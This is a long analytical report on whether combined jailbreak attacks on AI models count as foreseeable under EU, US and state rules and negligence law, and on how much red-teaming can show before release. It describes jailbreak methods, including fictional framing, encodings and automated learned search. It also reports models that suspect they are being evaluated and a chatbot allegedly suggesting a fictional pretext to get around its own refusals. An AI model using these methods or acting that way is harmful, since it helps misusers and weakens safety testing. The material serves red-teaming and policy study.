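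This requirement in Appendix 3.2 probably covers jailbreak tests, because the appendix applies to evaluations in general and mentions prompt engineering. Its main concern is measuring a model's abilities, which evaluators often do on a version with few safeguards, and tests of safeguards come under Appendix 3.3. But if the requirement didn't cover jailbreak tests, a company could meet the Code by testing its safeguards against attackers much weaker than the ones it worries about.

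The standard depends on what an attacker could find, which makes it more practical than asking whether someone could have predicted a prompt. An attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for a model like Grok 4.5 for a few hundred dollars at most, so the standard would cover almost any realistic misuser. The company behind a model like Claude Fable 5 would need to decide whether its scenarios include a specialist team with months to work on a jailbreak.

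The main weakness of the requirement is that the company writes those scenarios. A developer that considers only unskilled, casual attackers can pass with a very modest test. The scenarios have to be "appropriate", and the AI Office can disagree, but the Code gives no minimum budget or skill level for someone trying to jailbreak a model. It does give one for someone trying to steal a model, and its glossary describes "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A regulator could use a similar description for jailbreaks, though most developers could not come close to imitating a group of that size for every risk.

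### The boys and the paraffin lamp

The EU's rules set out what developers must do before release. If someone is later hurt, a court may have to decide whether the developer should pay damages. In Britain and the United States, that decision would usually depend partly on negligence law, which judges have developed case by case.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is a standard case on foreseeability. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps to explore. It fell into the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was badly burned. The lower courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because a child burning himself on a lamp was foreseeable, and a burn from an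 explosion was the same kind of injury, even though the accident had happened in an unexpected way.

Suppose a paper boat can injure a passer-by, and the paper-boat developer blocks the folding instructions for that reason. Someone uses the four-part combination to get the instructions and hurts a stranger with the boat. The developer foresaw this kind of injury. On the reasoning in *Hughes*, it would be no defence that the developer couldn't have predicted the encoding or the follow-up question, because those are details of how the injury came about.

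A developer would probably prefer to rely on *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A factory worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but no splash hurt anyone. A minute or two later, the lid caused a chemical reaction that nobody knew was possible, and the liquid erupted and burned another worker. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the eruption was a different kind of accident from the one the factory should have guarded against.

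The case resembles the argument that a combination of familiar techniques can be a new attack, because the factory's staff knew about the lid and the liquid but not how they would react together. It helps developers less than this similarity suggests, because nobody at the factory had any reason to suspect such a reaction, whereas developers have known since 2023 that some jailbreak techniques work much better together.

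American courts often consult the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's nonbinding summary of the law. Its third version limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A standard illustration is an adult who hands a loaded gun to a child. The adult is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on someone's toe, because the risk of a shooting is what made handing over the gun careless. Similarly, if a developer carelessly left its chemistry safeguards open to combined attacks, injuries from a chemical weapon would fall within the risk, whichever combination the attacker used.

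Both approaches leave room for argument about how broadly to describe the risk. A claimant would describe it as "someone gets past the safeguards and hurts people", which makes nearly every successful jailbreak foreseeable. The developer would describe it as "someone discovers an unusual interaction between four techniques", which makes almost none foreseeable. *Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile for much the same reason.

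### When someone breaks in on purpose

Unlike the boys in Edinburgh, who were playing, a jailbreaker is trying to defeat the safeguards and may then commit a serious crime. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another freely chose to do.

In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner wasn't liable because it hadn't known about earlier attempts to start fires there, and an empty cinema wasn't an obvious fire hazard. A frontier developer is in a weaker position on both points, because it constantly receives reports of jailbreaks and its own published tests often describe the dangers.

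Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. The Restatement (Third) applies its ordinary rule about the scope of the risk to intervening acts, with a similar result. For example, a security firm that carelessly leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by pointing out that the burglar acted deliberately, because the firm's job was to stop burglars. A developer's misuse safeguards likewise exist to stop attackers, so the fact that an attack was deliberate is a poor defence by itself.

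The attacker's motives are not the only reason the comparison with *Hughes* is weaker than it looks. The Post Office could have prevented the accident by leaving someone on guard or taking the lamps away, and the hazard would not have adapted to those precautions. Attackers choose a combination because the developer hasn't blocked it, and they try others when the developer does. A developer can therefore foresee that attacks will continue without having any reasonable way to prevent all of them.

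There was also little dispute in *Hughes* that leaving the manhole unattended was careless. The main argument was about whether liability for it extended to an explosion. In a jailbreak case, the claimant would first have to show that the developer was careless to release the model with the safeguards it had. The rule that an unusual chain of events is no defence would apply only if the claimant showed this.

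American courts sometimes approach carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. FAR.AI spent roughly $5,000 on its random search of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a successful attack could do $10 million of damage, a search at that price is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 2,000, leaving aside the cost of fixing whatever it finds. It is hard to see how a developer whose model had dozens of easily found jailbreaks could defend skipping the search. For a model on which the same search finds nothing, the reduction might be close to zero, and the formula gives much less support for repeating it with ever larger numbers of combinations.

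Courts don't usually do this calculation explicitly, and they also look at what others in the industry do. A claimant might therefore use FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But no rule makes a private standard binding, and the developer could answer that most of the industry hadn't adopted it.

The claimant would also have to prove that the jailbreak caused the injury, which could be difficult if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that several other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. That finding would be a strong argument against causation, but it is irrelevant to whether the rewording was foreseeable.

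### Developers who blamed the user

OpenAI has argued in at least two lawsuits that a user got around its safeguards. Neither case involved the weapons or cyberattack jailbreaks that frontier developers test for most heavily.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said this person used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use and needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. In April 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. He had to assume at that stage that the newspaper's factual allegations were true, so the decision doesn't settle how much the alleged hacking matters.

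OpenAI's argument was mostly about effort. If ordinary users would almost never see these outputs, then someone's tens of thousands of attempts to get them aren't good evidence of how people use the product. The point is reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for attackers. Developers themselves run far larger automated searches because they expect determined people to keep trying.

In the other case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It noted that its terms forbid users to bypass its protective measures, and listed unauthorised and "unforeseeable" use among the causes of the harm. His parents allege in their complaint that he got past some of ChatGPT's refusals by saying he wanted the information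 for fiction, and that ChatGPT itself had suggested this would be acceptable.

A defendant's answer only sets out its position, and companies routinely list every defence they might need. But if the complaint is accurate, the word "unforeseeable" is hard to defend. Fictional framing is among the oldest and best-documented jailbreak techniques, and it was the most effective single technique in Bugnot and colleagues' tests. Someone in distress who follows a chatbot's own suggestion is also very different from an attacker who assembles a four-part combination. The argument that a user circumvented the safeguards would be stronger in the attacker's case, although the developer would still have to explain why it hadn't expected attackers.

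### American guidance and the 2026 executive order

The most detailed US government guidance on these questions is still a draft. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The comment period closed in March 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still lists the guidelines as in consultation.

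The draft asks developers to anticipate "the possible ways in which malicious actors might use the model to cause harm" and to describe those actors. It also says that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if an adversary rewords the request or adds text to the prompt. Most combined attacks build on these two techniques, so a developer that follows the draft can't treat either as unexpected.

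Its red-teaming advice resembles Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code but is more specific. Developers should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the red team has less, developers should make its job easier, perhaps by giving it extra access to the model or by dividing a hard task into pieces. The red team should also know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. This is a sensible way to compensate for a company's red team having only weeks to test a model that the public can attack for years.

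NIST also advises developers to consider what may later become public about how to circumvent their safeguards, and to leave a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after release. It recommends a larger margin when the possible harm is more severe or less certain. It also advises developers to plan their responses to "plausible novel scenarios of misuse". Under this guidance, developers can therefore be expected to prepare for new attacks, even if only by planning a quick response.

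The federal government's newer policy is mostly about what models can do. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier version, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also bars the use of this framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

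Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered". The National Security Agency runs the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A capability test can show how much damage a jailbroken model might do, but measuring how hard the model is to jailbreak would take a separate test of the safeguards.

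The government may also run such tests. CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before its return, already had voluntary agreements to evaluate models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the framework under the order isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats combinations of public techniques as expected attacks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without releasing it. The government didn't wait for such a standard before imposing export controls on Fable 5, ten days after the order.

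The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computer systems, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Prosecuting the attacker doesn't excuse the developer, since a burglar and a negligent security firm can both be at fault.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. As in the EU's definition of systemic risk, "foreseeable" applies to the harm.

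The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from public sources other than AI models, so a jailbreak that produced only textbook chemistry would not meet it, however sophisticated the prompt. The definition also covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Amazon's researchers took several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into scripts, so a cyberattack carried out this way might not qualify, even if it did great damage.

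SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it doesn't specify which attacks they must test. A company that promised in its framework to test combined attacks and then didn't could face legal consequences. A vaguer framework might carry less legal risk under this part of the law, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to avoid specific commitments.

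The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, dealt with deliberate attackers much more directly. It attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced that conduct.

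"Probable consequence" is more demanding than "foreseeable" alone. A developer could admit that a jailbreak was possible and still argue that it wasn't probable. That argument would be weak if a search that took little effort had found working attacks, and stronger if a thorough search had found none. Later amendments replaced much of the Act with language modelled on California's, so the clause is more useful as an example of how a legislature might handle the problem than as a rule developers can rely on.

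### Which meaning each text adopts

The table matches these rules to the four meanings of "foreseeable". The last column is interpretation, because none of these provisions mentions combined jailbreaks.

| Rule | What has to be foreseeable or matched | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, misuse definition | Human behaviour, or interaction with other systems | Foreseeable as a class |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Serious negative effects | Foreseeable as a class, applied to the harm |
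| Code of Practice, Measure 7.2 | Conditions that would undermine the case for accepting the risks | Foreseeable as a class |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 | What a relevant misuser could get the model to do | Easy to find by search, given that misuser's skill and resources |
| NIST draft, red-teaming advice | What a comparable attacker could get past | Easy to find by search, on the same condition |
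| *Hughes* and the Restatement | The kind of harm, or the risk that made the conduct careless | The legal standard, which a foreseeable class can satisfy |
| California's SB 53 | A material risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable as a class, applied to the harm |

No rule in the table requires proof that a developer foresaw the particular combination. Arguing only that nobody could have guessed those four techniques in that wording would therefore be a weak defence for the paper-boat developer. It would do better to show that it had searched for combinations with at least as much skill and budget as it expected attackers to have, and had fixed what it found.

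## How much can be tested before release, and what a clean result shows

A developer can't try every combination of known jailbreak techniques before release, so it has to decide how many to try and what to conclude if none of them works.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a red team has a list of 60 public techniques. There are 1,770 ways to choose two of them (60 × 59 / 2) and 34,220 ways to choose three (60 × 59 × 58 / 6). Order can matter too, and counting each order separately gives 3,540 pairs and 205,320 triples.

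FAR.AI's random searches of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $4 to $5 per attack. At that price, a developer could test every pair of techniques for under $10,000 and every triple, in one order and one wording, for roughly $125,000 to $170,000.

Real attacks often contain more than three techniques, though, and each technique can be worded in many ways. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) examined 16,854 jailbreak prompts that ordinary people had sent to chatbots and found an average of about six tactics in each. GPT-4 did most of the labelling and counted small tricks such as adding a disclaimer, so a coarser list would give a lower average. Choosing six techniques from 60 gives about 50 million combinations, and testing them all would cost around $200 million. FAR.AI's toolkit has 21 augmentations that a tester can switch on or off, which gives about 2 million settings (2²¹) for each of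 its 23 core strategies, before adding any encoding or follow-up question.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the largest figure in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildJailbreak, the WildTeaming project's dataset, and calculated that combining one request with two tactics gives over 8 trillion possible instructions. Their formula counts each pair of tactics in both orders. Ignoring order leaves about 4.5 trillion, which would take some 12,000 years to test at a million a day.

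Much of that total comes from the number of requests. The tactics alone form about 89 million pairs, and many are probably near-duplicates, since WildTeaming sorted everything it mined into only 5,688 distinct clusters. The total, in the trillions, therefore depends partly on how finely someone divides the list of tactics.

### What no successes in 1,000 trials means

Exhaustive testing fails because its cost grows with the number of combinations. Sampling mostly avoids this problem, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that n random trials include at least one working attack is

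1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, so 46 attacks would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 165 attacks would have been needed for the same chance. A developer with weak safeguards can therefore discover the problem quickly.

If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, the upper bound on the share of combinations that work is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. This bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. If more than 0.3% of combinations worked, a sample of this size would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The rule of three approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

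The true share could be zero, but if it were 0.3%, about 100 of the 34,220 triples would be working attacks, as would about 300,000 of every 100 million variants in FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three for their $14,200 lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

More trials lower the bound, but slowly. With 10,000 clean trials it falls to 0.03%, or about ten triples. If only one triple works, a tester has to try 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore show that working attacks are rare without ruling them out.

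The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials must be random draws from the combinations that the claim covers. FAR.AI used at most one transformation per attack, so its result says nothing about chains of encodings.
- Every triple must have the same chance of selection. If the software seldom chooses certain techniques, working attacks that use them could go unnoticed.
- The test must recognise a success. If it misses one working attack in four, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, or about 137 triples.
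- The system must behave the same way in the test as after release. Timm and colleagues sent ordinary chat messages and did not run the models as agents. They also note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they spend longer reasoning, so a clean result at a high reasoning setting may not hold at a low one.

The last assumption may be getting less reliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model refuses partly because it suspects a test, its safety training could look better than it is, although this shouldn't affect a separate classifier.

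### Attackers don't choose at random

Suppose 100 of the 34,220 triples work. Someone choosing at random would need about 340 tries on average to find one. An expert who could narrow the list to 500 candidates, 50 of which work, would need about ten. The 0.3% bound is correct in both cases, so it gives little assurance that an expert would need many tries.

FAR.AI's expert found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 500 attempts. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.6%, but this applies only to attacks that the same person would choose in the same way. Another expert might choose different attacks and succeed more often.

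Attackers who learn from each reply behave even less randomly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks to seek answers to 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. By this measure, the attacks got 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, 1,315 from Opus 4.8 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining weakness.

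These were individual harmful answers across ten categories of harm, many presumably less serious than weapons, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks. But they show how much a clean result against fixed attacks can miss. Fable 5.1 also gave about twice as many harmful answers as Fable 5, so a developer can't assume that a good result for one version will hold for the next.

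### Borrowing pairwise testing from software

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have dozens of settings. One common solution is pairwise testing, which uses a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. This works because many faults appear whenever two particular settings are combined, whatever the others are.

The same approach could save a red team a lot of work. An attack with six techniques contains 15 pairs, so covering all 1,770 pairs takes at least 118 attacks, and a good design wouldn't need many more. By contrast, a random sample of 1,000 triples would miss about 18% of the pairs, or more than 300.

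The approach only partly carries over to jailbreak techniques, because they interfere with each other. Two techniques might work together until a third makes the prompt unreadable. The six-part attack would then fail, and the tester would wrongly rule out the pair. A failed test is therefore weak evidence about any particular pair, though a success is still informative.

Testing each pair alone avoids this problem and is practical, but it misses attacks that need three techniques. Suppose a system has an input classifier, a model and an output classifier, and each normally lets through 5% of harmful requests, but 80% if the attacker uses the right technique against it. An attack with two of the three techniques succeeds 3.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05), and an attack with all three succeeds 51% of the time. Pairwise testing therefore becomes less adequate as more layers of defence are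 added.

A reasonable compromise is to test every pair on its own and then sample longer combinations. The sample can also guide later tests. Timm and colleagues measured each technique's "lift", which is the success rate of random attacks that included it minus the rate of those that didn't. The five techniques their expert favoured most all had positive lift, while five that the expert never used had almost no lift or negative lift. A developer could therefore find many of the expert's favourites from random data. But lift is an average, so a technique that does nothing in most attacks and is essential in one will look useless.

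### A search that learns

A tester who notices that fictional framings keep working will probably try more of them. WildTeaming couldn't do this. It gave a language model a random selection of tactics and a harmful request to rewrite, then discarded rewrites that had gone off topic or lost their harmful purpose. Adaptive Instruction Composition, which Zymet and colleagues developed at the bank Capital One, uses the same ingredients but learns which ones to choose. Each round has five steps:

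1. The software draws 500 random candidates, each consisting of a harmful request and one or more tactics.
2. It converts the text of each candidate into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A small neural network predicts how likely each candidate is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The software then draws a score for each candidate from a bell curve centred on the prediction, with a wider curve for a less certain one, and picks the highest score. Promising candidates usually win, but unfamiliar ones sometimes do.
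4. One language model writes an attack from the chosen candidate, the target model replies, and a third model judges the reply.
5. The network updates its predictions. If the attack worked, the software removes that candidate from later rounds, so the network has to find others.

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds against each of three open-weight models. They tried a "subtle" setting, which explores more widely, and an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has already worked. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

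| Target | Random choice | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* says the system more than doubled the success rate of random choice, but this is true only of the aggressive setting. Against Llama 3 70B, that setting had 4,500 successes across 1,052 different harmful requests, while random choice had 876 across 864. Most of the extra successes were new ways of getting answers to requests that had already worked.

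These runs used one tactic per attack, so they don't test combined attacks in the sense used here. In a separate test with three tactics, learned search again had more than twice as many successes as random choice. But random choice did no better with three tactics than with one (2,503 successes with three and 2,521 with one on Mistral 7B, and 1,771 and 1,830 on Llama 3.3 70B). On these models, choosing good tactics helped much more than adding more.

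The network also worked across models. After training only on Mistral 7B, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on Llama 3 70B, compared with 9% for random choice. A developer could therefore train a search on its last model and use it on the next. An attacker could likewise train one on a model that anyone can download, although Zymet and colleagues didn't test whether this helps against closed commercial models.

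The most striking result should be read with some caution. On a public set of 400 harmful requests, the system found a working attack for all of them on Mistral 7B and for 93% on Llama 3 70B. But it had up to 150 attempts at each request, and a 1.8% chance of success per attempt would be enough to reach 93%. The system also relied on an automated judge that makes mistakes. Each run of 10,000 rounds took between 70 and 120 GPU hours.

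A more basic limitation is that the network needs some successful attempts before it can learn what they have in common. If the first several thousand attempts all fail, as they might on a well-protected model, the search is probably little better than random.

Developers can reduce this problem because they can see inside their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. If a change to an attack lowers the score but the classifier still blocks the request, a tester who can see the score knows the change helped, while an outsider would see only that the request was blocked again.

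Learned search also has no simple equivalent of the 0.3% bound, because each attempt depends on earlier ones. A developer therefore has good reason to use random sampling to measure how common working attacks are, and learned search to find as many of them as possible.

### What developers test now

Frontier developers already combine automated search, invited experts and bounties. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of automated testing for GPT-5.6 Sol would be enough for at least 5,800 runs of Adaptive Instruction Composition, if the GPUs were comparable. UK AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, so automated search on that scale evidently doesn't replace skilled people.

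In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI says that it got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, although they were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. OpenAI fixed the weakness before release, but two security companies reported getting harmful output from GPT-5 a day after it came out. The outside testing was clearly worthwhile, but finding and fixing one complete bypass didn't mean that no others remained.

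Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing on Claude Fable 5 without a universal jailbreak. If every hour of testing were equally likely to produce one, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, ten people working full time for a week would have about a 70% chance of finding one. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 hours of testing is too little to rule out success by a small, determined team.

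Testers also vary a lot in skill. In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack one of its classifier systems, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Only one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. If one person was responsible, a challenge with 50 of the 339 participants, chosen at random, would have had about an 85% chance of missing the jailbreak. Whether the best attackers take part therefore matters more than the number of hours or participants.

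The length of testing also matters. Anthropic says that sustained work with government testers uncovers more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations do. Help Net Security names UK AISI and the evaluation group METR among the organisations that tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest models, before release. But a list of testers doesn't show how long they looked for jailbreaks or whether they combined techniques systematically.

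Developers tend to define the attacks they look for by what those attacks achieve. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, and participants can presumably combine any techniques. A clean result there wouldn't rule out narrow jailbreaks like the rewording that Amazon's researchers used. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a separate section on highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known. That category covers finished attacks, but a combination of public techniques may not be public until someone assembles it.

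Some combinations involve more than prompting. FAR.AI found that combining jailbreaks with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, removes safeguards more effectively than fine-tuning on harmful data alone. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports harmfulness scores close to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A developer could test every pair of prompting techniques and still miss this, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its models also needs to test jailbreaks combined with fine-tuning.

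Monitoring after release gives a different kind of clean result, which is useful because it covers real users. After Pliny's claim about Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. But an attack that disguises a request well enough to fool a classifier may also fool the people or software reviewing the logs.

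### How far each view would have a developer search

The table shows what a red team with 60 techniques would learn from a clean result in each kind of test.

| Test | Number of attacks | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single techniques | 60 | No technique works alone in the wording tested |
| All pairs | 1,770, or 3,540 in both orders | No pair works alone in the wording tested |
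| Random triples | 1,000 | Probably no more than 0.3% of triples work |
| Expert-guided combinations | 500 | This expert's choices probably work no more than 0.6% of the time |
| Adaptive or learned search | Depends on the budget | This searcher failed with this budget |

Someone who thinks public combinations are foreseeable by default would expect at least the first three tests, because each requires few resources and uses only public material. Expert-guided tests also fit this view. It is less clear whether adaptive attacks do, because nobody can list them all in advance.

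Someone who thinks combinations can be new attacks might excuse a developer for missing a particular combination of three techniques, but only if the developer had searched seriously, so this view doesn't justify stopping after the first row either.

If severity matters most, a developer might stop after random sampling for a model that could do little harm even without safeguards, but pay for months of adaptive attacks on a model that can find unknown software flaws.

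A developer also needs a rule for when to stop, and the likely attacker's budget is a sensible place to start. This is broadly in line with official guidance that developers should match the attackers they worry about. But matching the number of attempts is not enough. Suppose the attacker can make 100 random attempts, and the developer also makes 100 and finds nothing. The upper bound on the success rate per attempt is then about 3%, and at that rate the attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

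To be 95% confident that this attacker has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the developer needs about 5,840 clean trials, or 58 times the attacker's number of attempts. At FAR.AI's prices, that would cost between $21,000 and $30,000. Testing to the same standard against an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts would cost between $2 million and $3 million. These figures assume that both sides choose their attempts at random, so a developer that expects skilled attackers should spend much of the money on skilled testers instead.

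Testing continues after the first release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations recommends testing safeguards again if the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Attackers' methods can also change, so the AILuminate researchers recommended another evaluation whenever a new class of attack appears.

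Retesting for one new technique is fairly cheap. A developer that adds a 61st technique to its list can test only the combinations that include it, which are 60 pairs and 1,770 triples. At FAR.AI's prices, testing them all would cost less than $10,000.

A developer should also test many versions of any attack it claims to have fixed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the classifier would have to block all of about 300 varied attempts. Even then, if exactly 1% of rewordings worked, someone who tried 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

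### The cost of blocking too much

A model that refused every request would pass all these tests, so a clean result means little unless the developer also reports how many legitimate requests its safeguards block.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses such as writing exploits, low-risk uses such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses such as debugging. It aims to block the first two groups, but its safety margin also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

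Attackers are rare, so even a small error rate affects many honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 from attackers and about 20,000 from honest users. Making the classifier strict enough to catch the one remaining attacker's request could easily block thousands more from honest users.

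Anthropic has since reduced these drawbacks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept its restrictions on subjects such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security says that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Organisations can also apply for access to Mythos.

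Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably did little to stop attackers, or the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The company could check this claim by running the same combined attacks on both versions. Without that comparison, fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers have improved or that they now miss more attacks.

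Training a model to resist combined attacks can also make it refuse harmless requests, because it may learn to treat stories, personas and unusual formats as suspicious in themselves. *WildTeaming at Scale* tried to prevent this by including harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks in its training data, and found that models needed both these and the harmful examples to become safe without refusing too much.

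After trying the story, credential, encoding and follow-up question with the forbidden paper boat, a red team can try them again with a harmless question about folding a napkin. If the system blocks the napkin question too, it is probably reacting to the techniques rather than the request, and it may refuse novelists and programmers who write that way for ordinary reasons.
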